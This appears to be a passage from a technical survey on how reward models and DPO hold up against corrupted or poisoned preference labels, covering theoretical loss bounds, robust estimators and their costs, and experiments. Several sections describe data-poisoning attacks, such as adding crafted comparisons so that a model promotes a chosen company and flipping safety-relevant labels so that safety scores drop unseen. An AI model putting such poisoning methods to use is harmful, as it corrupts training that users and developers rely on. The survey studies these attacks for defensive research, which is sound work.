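Responses can also be overrated without an attacker. Suppose 1,000 styles are all exactly as good as the standard answer, and honest annotators compare each style with that answer 20 times. The luckiest style will typically win about 17 times, which gives it a score of 1.73 instead of zero. With 2,000 comparisons per style, the highest score would be only about 0.15.

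Theorists measure the damage by the policy's loss relative to a target policy, which can be the best possible policy or any other that we would like to match. Let J be a policy's average true reward, and Ĵ its average reward according to the reward model. Zhou and colleagues split the loss of the trained policy π̂ into three parts:

J(target) − J(π̂) = [J(target) − Ĵ(target)] + [Ĵ(target) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

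The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Only the other two parts can be, and they are the amounts by which the reward model underrates the target and overrates π̂. In the example, these are 0 and 2.25, and the middle part is −0.05.

If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, each of these two errors is at most the length of the error in θ, so the loss is at most twice that length. This bound is useful when the comparisons cover every feature direction well. Otherwise, the error in θ can be large in a direction they rarely cover, and training may exploit that direction.

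### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

Pessimism is a way to avoid overrated responses. The learner first finds the rewards that are consistent with the data, allowing for chance and for false labels. It then scores each policy by the lowest value it gets under any of those rewards, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the learner in the example knows that up to 0.051% of all labels may be false. All of them could be on the rare style, where they would make up 51% of the labels. The rare style's honest win rate could therefore be as low as 25%, giving a worst-case reward of −1.10. On the best style, the same number of false labels would make up only about 0.5%, so its reward is at least 1.07, and the learner correctly chooses it.

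Pessimism can't help if the target itself is rare in the comparisons. If the best style had also appeared in only 0.1% of them, its worst-case reward would have been −1.15, so the learner would have kept the standard answer and lost 1.10.

The learner also needs a valid upper limit on the corrupted fraction. Suppose it allowed for 0.01% false labels, but the attacker flipped all of the rare style's losses, which make up 0.075% of the dataset. The rare style would appear to win every comparison, and the learner would calculate its worst-case win rate as 90% and choose it.

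Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the general method values each policy relative to a reference policy, which serves as the standard answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that, without a suitable reference, the bound on the loss may not shrink to zero even with unlimited honest data.

If the true reward is among those the learner considers, a policy's worst-case advantage over the reference can't exceed its true advantage. A learner that rates policies by their worst-case advantage therefore never overrates the one it chooses, and the remaining loss depends on how uncertain the target policy's reward is.

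### What the guarantees cover

Several measures describe how well a dataset covers a target policy. The relative condition number compares the feature differences between the target's and the reference's responses with the feature differences in the data. It is the mean square of the first divided by that of the second, in the direction where this ratio is largest. In the example, it is 10 for a target that always uses the best style and 1,000 for one that always uses the rare style. The generalised coverage ratio uses only the target's average features. Concentrability is the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the policy that generated the data, averaged over the target's responses.

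| Source | Adversary | What the data must cover | Policy loss as ε varies | Other main factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Adaptive; changes labels and responses | Every direction | Slightly worse than ε | 1/ξ, and exponential in feature length |
| Mandal and colleagues | Same | The target, by relative condition number | ε^(1/4) for small ε | 1/γ in the √ε terms, powers of d |
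| Mandal and colleagues | Same | The target, by relative condition number and generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 1/γ, d^(3/2) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Adaptive; changes labels only | Every direction | ε | 1/(γξ) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same | The target, by relative condition number | √ε | 1/γ, √d |
| Weng and colleagues | Huber contamination of labels | The target, by concentrability | ε | Exponential in the range of rewards |

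We can't rank these results by their power of ε alone. Weng and colleagues get a bound of order ε with weak coverage partly because their adversary can't choose which comparisons to corrupt. Mandal and colleagues' rates are slower, but they hold against an attacker who rewrites responses. Mandal and colleagues also treat each response as a sequence of H decisions, and their first bound grows with H³. The other two papers assign one reward to the whole response.

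The rate of ε^(1/4) comes from the way Mandal and colleagues search for the worst reward. For each candidate reward, a robust reinforcement-learning method finds a good policy and estimates its value, with an error of order √ε. The search then uses differences between these inexact values to estimate how the value changes with the reward weights. Estimating the slope this way turns an error of f into one of order √f, so the √ε error becomes ε^(1/4). If the robust method also returns the policy's average features, these give the slope directly and the rate improves to √ε. At ε = 1%, ε^(1/4) is 0.32 and √ε is 0.10. The ε^(1/4) version is also far from practical, since its theorem requires more than 10²⁰ comparisons for 768 features and ε = 1%, leaving out constants.

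The factors in the last column can matter more than the rate. Weng and colleagues' bound contains e^(2R) times the square root of the concentrability, where R is the range of rewards. If R is 2 and the concentrability is 4, this product is about 109. With 1% corruption, the bound on the loss is then 1.1, more than half the reward range, before including the theorem's unspecified constant. If R is 5, the bound is too loose to be useful at that level of corruption.

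The bounds of order √ε may be loose. If the target's style appears in a share m of the comparisons, label flips can change its observed win rate by at most ε/m. For a fixed m, the damage in this example is therefore proportional to ε. The known lower bound on the policy's loss is also of order ε.

All of these results assume the Bradley–Terry model. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues extend their method to cyclic preferences, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no reward function fits. In that setting, they judge a policy by how often its responses beat those of the strongest opposing policy.

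### The missing factor in Mandal and colleagues' proof

The original version of Mandal and colleagues' first guarantee contained no factor for the size of the reward gaps. Zhou and colleagues trace this to a reversed inequality. The proof needs a lower limit on the curvature of the logistic loss, but it used 1/4, which is the maximum. The curvature shrinks as reward gaps grow and is only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so if gaps can be that large, the original bound was too small by a factor of about 38.

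Mandal and colleagues' revised version, dated 1 July 2026, corrects the direction of the inequality. Its theorem now includes a factor of e^(2L), where L is an upper bound on the length of a response's feature vector. The summary of results at the start of the paper still omits it. The correction doesn't affect the other two guarantees, which already accounted for the flattening of the curve.

If reward gaps never exceed L, as the proof assumes, the new factor is larger than it needs to be. For L = 2, the proof uses a lower bound of 0.0046 on the curvature, but the actual minimum is 0.105. The assumption may not hold, however, because the algorithm allows θ to have a length of up to √(Hd). With 768 features and H = 1, gaps could be as large as 28L. Unless something else limits the fitted rewards, the exponential factor may have to be much larger.

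### Why DPO needs the data to cover more policies

DPO has no separate reward model or set of plausible rewards, so it can't apply pessimism in the way described above. Its loss depends only on how the new policy changes the relative probabilities of the responses in each comparison.

Suppose the old policy gives responses A and B with probability 49.5% each and response C with probability 1%. The dataset happens to contain only comparisons of A with B, in which A wins 75% of the time. With β = 1, these two new policies fit the labels equally well:

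| | A | B | C | Concentrability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near the data | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 1.25 |
| Almost always gives C | 0.75% | 0.25% | 99% | 98 |

Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, but the second is disastrous if C is a terrible response. Ruling out the second policy would require data about C, even though a good target policy rarely produces C.

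For this reason, Zhou and colleagues' bound for DPO depends on the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class, whereas their bound for pessimistic reward learning depends only on the target policy's, which is often much smaller. They cite a 2024 result by Song and colleagues that standard DPO can't avoid the stronger requirement.

Square χPO builds pessimism into direct training by using the implicit reward from χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO. If u is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the implicit reward is β log u in DPO and β(u + log u) in χPO. The extra term penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. For the policy that almost always gives C, the implicit reward gap between C and A is 8.8β under DPO and 108β under χPO. The guarantee assumes a limit on implicit reward gaps, which keeps the policy from relying too heavily on responses the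 old policy rarely gave.

Weng and colleagues use the same method for their bound of order ε, which assumes a suitable choice of β. The theorem also covers nonlinear policies, provided that the policy class contains the best policy under the method's penalty.

### Privacy noise before or after corruption

A learner that corrects for privacy noise with a flip rate of q also multiplies the effect of any false labels added after the noise by c = 1/(1 − 2q), which is 2.2 for a privacy parameter ρ of 1 and 4.1 for ρ = 0.5. Weng and colleagues prove that this factor carries over to the trained policy. The policy's loss due to corruption is of order ε if the false labels enter before the noise, and cε if they enter afterwards. They argue from known limits on simpler problems that the factor is unavoidable.

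This makes it important to control what happens to the labels after noise is added. An annotator whose own device randomises the labels could bypass it and submit a false label directly, which has the same effect as corruption after the noise, the more harmful order. If a trusted party instead holds the raw labels and protects privacy during training, Zhou and colleagues find in *Square χPO* that the errors from privacy and corruption add up.

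Zhou and colleagues tested the two orders on GPT-2 Large with 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. They corrupted 10% of the labels at random and trained with rDPO, which corrects for the noise. A larger language model then judged the trained model's responses against those from before preference training.

| Privacy parameter ρ | Win rate, corruption before noise | Win rate, corruption after noise |
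|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The differences agree with the theory, but the experiment is small. At ρ = 1, the gap of 4.2 points is less than the standard deviation of about 5 points across training runs. Part of the effect also comes from a difference in the number of wrong labels. Noise added after corruption flips some wrong labels back to correct ones, so at ρ = 0.5 about 40% of the final labels were wrong, compared with 44% when the noise came first.

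### Learning while the labels arrive

An online learner collects comparisons during training, using responses from its current policy. Its regret is the total policy loss over K rounds. Papers on this setting often limit the attacker to C false labels in total, instead of a fraction ε of the labels.

Online methods often use optimism, the reverse of pessimism. They choose the policy that would do best under the most favourable reward consistent with the data. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy will generate it, annotators will reject it and its score will fall. With a fixed dataset, no new labels correct the mistake.

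The simplest version of this problem is the dueling bandit, where the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), by Di, He and Gu, describes a 2021 algorithm for a fixed list of options. Its regret is the best possible without corruption, plus a term proportional to C. Di, He and Gu study options described by features, where an adversary controls a minority of the labels.

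*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) takes a method that limits each label's influence before the label arrives and adapts it to sequences of decisions. The learner calculates its uncertainty u about the reward in the direction of the next comparison. If u exceeds a threshold χ, the comparison gets a weight of χ/u. Each label can then contribute at most χ to the error, measured on the same scale as u, so C false labels can contribute at most χC. The learner widens its set of plausible rewards by that amount, which requires knowing an upper limit on C.

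Ni and Lai also change the objective. Their learner maximises the average reward in the worst fraction a of outcomes, which finance calls the conditional value-at-risk. With known dynamics and rewards of limited size, they prove that the regret is of order

(d/γ)√(K/a) + dC/(γa),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The first term is the cost of learning from honest labels and the second is the cost of the flips. Concentrating on bad outcomes makes false labels more harmful. If the reward is wrong by 1 on 1% of outcomes, the ordinary average shifts by 0.01, but the average over the worst fifth can shift by 0.05.

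The flips add less to the loss than learning does as long as C is below about √(aK). For 6,000 rounds and a = 0.2, that is about 35 flips, or 0.6% of the labels. If the attacker instead corrupts a constant fraction ε of the labels, C grows with K, and the bound on the average loss per round never falls below the order of dε/(γa). For a = 1, this floor depends on d and ε in the same way as the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved for fixed datasets.

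In simulations with 6,000 rounds, a = 0.2 and 20 flips, weighting the comparisons cut total regret roughly in half. With known dynamics, total regret was 2,603–2,700 across four types of attack, compared with 5,367–5,505 for a method that allowed for the same number of flips but gave every comparison full weight. A learner that did not allow for flips sometimes had lower regret, because it considered a smaller set of rewards. But with 80 flips, that set excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials, so the learner's guarantee no longer applied.

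Weng and colleagues study online learning under Huber contamination, where the budget is again a fraction, ε. Their bound on the final policy's loss is of order ε plus a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the learner gathers its own data, the bound depends on how well the best single source of responses could cover every policy in the class, rather than on how well an existing dataset covers the target. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

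## What have experiments on trained models found?

Most of the theory assumes fixed features, so the evidence for neural networks that learn their own features comes mainly from experiments. Most of these experiments flip labels at random, and the models still work well after many flips. A few experiments change the data to hit a particular target, and far fewer changes are then enough to do serious damage.

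### Random flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy with the original labels. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model scores 70% with the original labels and keeps 79% of that, its accuracy falls to 55%, and it loses about three quarters of its lead over guessing.

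Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times at each flip rate and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times, then tested both on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels flipped and fell to chance only at 50%.

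| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost by the smaller model | Test pairs it ranks differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | not reported |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

The reward margin, which is the average amount by which the preferred response in a test pair outscores the other, shrank much faster. It fell to half its clean value at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

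False labels can enter a dataset without an attacker, and annotators may not notice. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. The recorded labels were correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how many labels in real datasets are false. It does suggest that asking annotators to review their answers would catch few recording errors. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Nobody found the bug until months after release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

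Some datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers a response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random. A random level favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences.

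| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench score | RM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard tests of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline, which is true of RM-Bench but not of RewardBench. In another test, they moved every label up or down by one level, and the RewardBench average stayed at 0.846. This change is much milder because a one-level shift can create or remove a slight preference but can't reverse one. The score on the reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 0.804 to 0.881 after the shift, which suggests the scores are noisy enough that differences of a few points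 between models may mean little.

Generative reward models write out an assessment before they give a score or a verdict. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared their generative model of the same name with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With 10–20% of the labels flipped, the Bradley–Terry model's best RewardBench accuracy declined steadily, while PaTaRM's was slightly higher than with clean labels. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise keeps the model from relying on superficial shortcuts. With 50% flipped, the Bradley–Terry model fell to chance, while PaTaRM dropped and then partly recovered.

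A random half of the labels were wrong, so they carried no information about which response was better, and the recovery can't have come from them. Jian and colleagues attribute it partly to what the model had learned in an earlier stage of training. The result therefore shows that PaTaRM's training destroys less of the model's existing knowledge, but not that PaTaRM can learn from such data. Not all generative models have this property. A more standard one, which reads both responses and picks a winner, fell from 81.4% to 53.0% within 32 training steps at the same flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped, it learned more slowly than on clean labels but ended slightly higher, at 87.2% compared with 86.5%.

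One recent experiment measured the quality of the responses that reward models select after training on noisy labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels compared with always preferring the higher-scoring response. They then trained smaller reward models and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as √(log M), whether or not the labels were noisy. The similar growth rate does not show that the gains were equally large. The noise also matched the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry fit and was concentrated on near-ties, so it resembles honest disagreement more than corruption.

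### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks every reward gap but reverses none. At a flip rate of 30%, gaps of 1, 2 and 5 shrink to 0.37, 0.63 and 0.83.

Accuracy still falls somewhat in practice because, with finite data, chance can more easily overturn a weaker signal. The error bound that Weng and colleagues proved for random flips grows as 1/(1 − 2q), so flipping 30% of the labels should hurt accuracy about as much as discarding 84% of the comparisons. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy obtained with the whole dataset, so with 30% flips their models should have lost about 5% of their accuracy on that dataset. The actual loss was 7–21%, so the calculation explains only part of the drop.

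Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while many individual rankings change, because the changes mostly cancel out. At a flip rate of 10%, Wu's smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of this would probably happen between two clean training runs as well. But the changes weren't entirely random, because the models relied more on length as the flip rate rose. The correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% flips.

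Measuring the margin reveals shrinkage that accuracy misses, but it can overstate the damage. If every reward gap halves, picking the highest-scoring response still selects the same one. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old policy, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer could undo it by halving the penalty. Lost margin is a serious problem only when the order of responses also changes or some gaps shrink much more than others.

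The measured margins don't quite follow the theory either. A fit that matched the label probabilities would lose half of a small gap at a flip rate of 25%, and half of a larger gap sooner. Gaps in HH-RLHF are probably small, since the clean DeBERTa model agreed with only about two thirds of the test labels, so we would expect the margin to halve at around 24%. DeBERTa lost half of its margin well before that and Gemma well after. Overconfidence in the clean model could explain DeBERTa's early drop, because it would inflate the starting margin. Gemma's late drop is harder to explain, since a 25% flip rate should at least halve any gap. It may be due to how these networks train, or to having only three runs.

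A low calibration error is not evidence of clean labels. A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback reduced the trained model's calibration error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the noise pushed predictions towards 50%. Even a model that has learned nothing is perfectly calibrated if it gives every response an even chance.

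Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a model's errors. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and their own model on the same clean data. When the ordinary model ranked a pair wrongly, its rewards for the two responses differed by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for theirs. Part of this gap may arise because the two models' rewards can be on different scales.

Wu also tested corrupted reward models by having them choose responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the clean reward model judged the choice. Picking with clean rewards improved the clean model's score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained on 50% flipped labels gave no improvement over a random choice. In every case, including that one, the corrupted model's own scores rose with more candidates, so a developer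 who watched only those scores would conclude that selection was working.

Statistical tests can detect corruption that doesn't show up in accuracy. Wu detected flipped labels at every rate from 10% up by comparing several models trained on altered labels with several trained on clean ones. But this method requires a dataset already known to be clean, and a developer who had one could train on it instead.

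### Chosen labels and added comparisons

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who wants a language model to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, more often and in a positive or negative light. The attacker adds comparisons to a public dataset and writes some of the responses in them. The researchers tested this attack on Stanford Human Preferences and part of HH-RLHF, and measured how often the reward model scored a reply with the target content above the reply that annotators had originally preferred.

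| | HH-RLHF (helpful part) | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons added, relative to the original dataset | 4.6% | 1% |
| Target content wins, clean reward model | 22% | 65% |
| Target content wins, attacked reward model | 88% | 90% |
| Ordinary test accuracy, clean | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary test accuracy, attacked | 71.8% | 72.7% |

The effect carried over to the language model when Baumgärtner and colleagues trained it on the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt. In most of their experiments, one round of this training was enough to double the frequency of the target content. Automatic detection didn't work as a defence, because the added replies closely resembled ordinary ones. Using separate data for the reward model and for the language model's initial training reduced the effect.

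We should expect the unchanged test accuracy. Suppose 1% of the test comparisons involve the target, and the clean model gets 75% of those right. If an attack reverses the model's preference on all of them, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The HH-RLHF test set has about 2,300 comparisons, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.9 points, and even a completely successful attack would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

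In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. With clean labels, the two models scored 92.3 and 94.9 on the safety part of RewardBench and about 89 on the chat part. Their attack, which only flipped a small set of labels chosen for their relevance to safety, substantially lowered the safety score but hardly affected the chat score, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop. Using the same method to find and remove the comparisons that contributed least to safety improved the safety score.

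Neither defence has a guarantee, and an attacker who knows about them may be able to adapt. The trimming rules of Yang and colleagues did little against label flips chosen to reach a particular target policy.

### Does the theory predict the difference?

The theory explains the result of the attack on mentions of a company. Few honest comparisons involve Coca-Cola, and rarely tested preferences are the easiest to overturn. Random flips have less effect because they are spread across the whole dataset. If 2% of comparisons test a 75–25 preference, an attacker can erase it by flipping 0.5% of the dataset's labels, while flipping the same number at random lowers the reward gap only from 1.10 to 1.09.

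Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to impose a chosen policy on a linear model. The number depends on the size of the existing dataset, how its feature differences are distributed, and how well the target policy agrees with the existing data. Their attacker knows the whole system and can find two responses with any feature difference, which is a generous assumption for real text. They also find that DPO tends to stay closer to its starting policy than reinforcement learning does when the target is far away.

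Rarity explains the safety result less well, because nearly all of the training comparisons in that experiment concerned safety. The attacker's advantage there is that some labels have more influence than others. In the earlier linear example with Gaussian features, flipping the most influential 1% of labels shifts the average gradient by 0.029, about seven times the 0.004 shift from flipping a random 1%. This advantage is much smaller than the one an attacker gets from a rarely tested preference.

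One of Wu's results contradicts the linear theory. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close calls.

A linear model should show the opposite pattern. With Gaussian features, the 30% of comparisons with the largest gaps supply about three quarters of the gradient that pulls θ towards the honest preference, while the 30% with the smallest gaps supply about 2%. Flipping the large-gap comparisons would therefore reverse the fit. In the simulated-robot tests of Bukharin and colleagues, flipping the 25% of labels with the largest true reward differences ruined most of the trained policies, which agrees with the linear theory.

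A different reading of "smallest gap" doesn't resolve the conflict either. If the lowest-ranked pairs were the ones the clean model got wrong, flipping them would have brought the labels closer to that model's predictions, which should have strengthened the signal. Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the gaps. Until someone repeats the test, it is weak evidence that flipping near-ties does the most damage.

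### What a test can establish about a breakdown point

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the breakdown point. Baumgärtner and colleagues added malicious records to HH-RLHF that made up about 4.4% of the resulting dataset. On average, these records reversed the reward model's preference between the target replies and the originally preferred ones. If failure means reversing this preference and the attacker can add records, the model's breakdown point is at most about 4.4%. A better attack might need far fewer records. On Stanford Human Preferences, 1% malicious data was enough to strengthen a preference that the clean model already had on average, which shows a large error but not a reversal.

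A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound on the breakdown point, because another attack with the same budget might succeed. Trying every attack is infeasible, since there are more than 10^3,900 ways to flip 1% of the labels in HH-RLHF. The proofs for the ordinary fit cover every attack, but only for linear models with fixed features.

Surviving random flips is even weaker evidence that a method can withstand malicious labels. Given enough data, the ordinary fit can also keep its accuracy with 30% random flips, so a new method that does the same hasn't shown an advantage. Such a test can still show which method makes better use of a limited dataset.

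The breakdown point also depends on what counts as failure. For Wu's smaller model, it is about 16% against random flips if failure means losing half of the margin, and about 50% if it means losing all signal. These figures include only the flips added in the experiment. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original HH-RLHF labels were already wrong. If so, the margin halved when 23–26% of all labels were wrong.

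Most of the reward models in these experiments had between 86 million and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones could be more or less robust to flipped labels. Halving Gemma's margin took about twice as many flips as halving that of the much smaller DeBERTa, but in Shen and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, a model with 7 billion parameters lost more accuracy than models with 350 million and 1 billion.

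## What does robustness cost when the labels are honest?

Robust estimators give up some precision on honest data in exchange for protection against corrupted data. The median needs about 57% more records than the mean to estimate the centre of Gaussian data equally precisely, so its efficiency is 64%. Compromises between the two need less extra data, about 6% for averaging the middle 80% of the values and about 20% for averaging the middle half.

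When the data are symmetric, a developer can make up this kind of loss by collecting more data, because all of these estimators approach the same centre. Honest preference labels usually aren't symmetric. The median of 750 votes for A (coded 1) and 250 for B (coded 0) is 1, which would mean that annotators always prefer A. A larger sample with the same split has the same median. Several robust methods for preferences also have a bias that collecting more honest labels doesn't remove.

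### Discarding honest disagreement

Suppose 1,000 honest labels split 750–250 in favour of A over B, and a learner uses a trimmed likelihood that allows for 10% false labels. Trimming discards the 100 worst-fitting labels, all of them votes for B, which leaves a split of 750–150 and raises the fitted reward gap from 1.10 to 1.61. If the learner allows for 25%, trimming discards every vote for B and the gap becomes infinite, unless something else bounds the parameters. In general, trimming a fraction ε changes the gap from log(p/(1 − p)) to log(p/(1 − p − ε)), where p is the fraction of labels that favour A.

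Other methods also move the estimate when nobody has attacked. The table gives the fitted gap for a single pair with unlimited honest labels.

| Method | 60–40 split | 75–25 split | 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Trimmed likelihood, 10% | 0.69 | 1.61 | ∞ |
| Correction for a 10% flip rate | 0.51 | 1.47 | ∞ |
| R³M, pulls capped at 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.83 |
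| Quadratic penalty of strength 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Square loss | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Exaggerating the gap between two responses keeps the same winner, but it can erase the difference between two good responses. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, with 500 comparisons of each pair. Then 75 of the 1,000 labels favour C. Trimming 10% of the labels removes all 75, so both fitted gaps to C become infinite and the fit no longer ranks B above A.

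Trimming can also badly distort a single preference. As a fit discards dissenting labels, the remaining dissenting labels become less likely under the fit, so the best trimmed fit keeps discarding from the same preference. In the dataset with 100 equally covered directions and 75–25 preferences, Mandal and colleagues' guarantee allows ε to be at most 0.2%. Trimming 0.2% of the labels can remove four fifths of the dissenting labels in one direction, which raises that direction's gap from 1.10 to 2.71 and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

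### Costs that more data can repair

Correcting for random flips requires more data and may introduce bias. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), where q is the flip rate. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many when q = 0.2.

The actual increase in data needed depends on how strongly annotators agree. With real flips at q = 0.2, a direct calculation gives 2.8 times the data for an evenly split pair, 3.4 times for a 75–25 preference and 5.9 times for a 90–10 one. Most of this increase comes from the flips themselves. If the labels are honest but the learner still assumes q = 0.2, the correction makes the standard error of the vote share 1.67 times as large and biases the share. For a 75–25 preference, the corrected share is (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6, or 92%, which corresponds to a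 reward gap of 2.40.

The table shows no bias for the square loss, but this loss can use honest labels inefficiently when feature differences vary. Suppose half of the comparisons have a difference of 1, half have a difference of 3, and θ is 1.10. The comparisons with a difference of 3 carry about 62% of the information about θ, but the square loss gives them little weight because their reward gap is already 3.30. It needs about 65% more comparisons than the ordinary fit for the same precision, slightly worse than the median's 57%.

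Dropping comparisons with extreme features is expensive for a similar reason. Croux and colleagues compared their weighted likelihood with the ordinary fit on 1,000 clean simulated datasets of 100 observations each:

| | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, first weight | 0.0055 | 0.0103 |
| Mean squared error, second weight | 0.0048 | 0.0094 |
| Mean squared error, intercept | 0.0453 | 0.0590 |
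| Observations classified correctly | 63.76% | 63.39% |

The paper calls the two procedures almost equivalent on clean data. That is fair for classification, but the error in the weights nearly doubled, as if almost half of the observations had been discarded. The rule should drop only about 2.5% of honest Gaussian records, and those carry about 12% of the information. The larger loss suggests that the rule dropped more records than intended, possibly because the most compact three quarters of the data understate the spread of the whole.

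In the same simulation, the weighted fit with the first weight has a mean squared error 0.0048 higher than the ordinary fit's on clean data, but 0.0086 lower when 11 bad leverage points are present. It therefore lowers the error on average if the chance of such an attack is above about 36%. With ten times as many observations and outliers, the extra variance would shrink about tenfold while the ordinary fit's bias would stay the same, so that threshold would fall to about 3%.

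### Trim-K without an attack

Yang and colleagues separate the harm their defence does to clean data from the harm done by flipped labels it fails to remove. Removing the K of the N comparisons with the largest possible shifts changes the average clean gradient by at most 4βK/N. When β = 1 and K is 30% of the data, this limit is 1.2. The average gradient can't be longer than 2, so the bound is weak at that level.

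The measured cost was smaller. On 160,000 clean comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, they recorded the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns:

| Training on clean labels | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Either rule with K = 0 | 0 |
| Soft-Trim-K, wrongly assuming 30% flips | 0.007 |
| Trim-K, wrongly assuming 30% flips | 0.018 |
| Quadratic penalty of strength 0.001, with K = 0 | 0.069 |

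Flipping 30% of the labels at random moved undefended DPO by 0.041, so the penalty did more harm on clean data than those flips did without a defense. Which comparisons a rule removes also matters, because those that could do the most damage if flipped are also among the most useful when honest. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number at random instead of with Trim-K, using the penalty in both cases, the divergence on clean data was 0.0086 lower.

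The defence can cost more than the attack. In a second experiment, with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, flips aimed at a target policy gave these divergences, on a scale that isn't comparable with the one above:

| Labels flipped | Stanford: no defence / Trim-K with penalty | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
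| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

At a 5% budget, the defence at least roughly doubled the damage on every dataset. The penalty alone gave nearly the same results, and Trim-K without the penalty did no better than undefended DPO at any budget. But the attack algorithm matched its target poorly at 5%, so a better attack might make the defence worthwhile even at that budget.

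Yang and colleagues also fixed the attack at 20% and varied the K that the defender assumed, from zero to 32% of the data. Without the penalty, a larger K generally gave worse results, and the divergence on the Stanford data rose from 0.074 to 0.089. With the penalty, the divergence on that data fell slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036.

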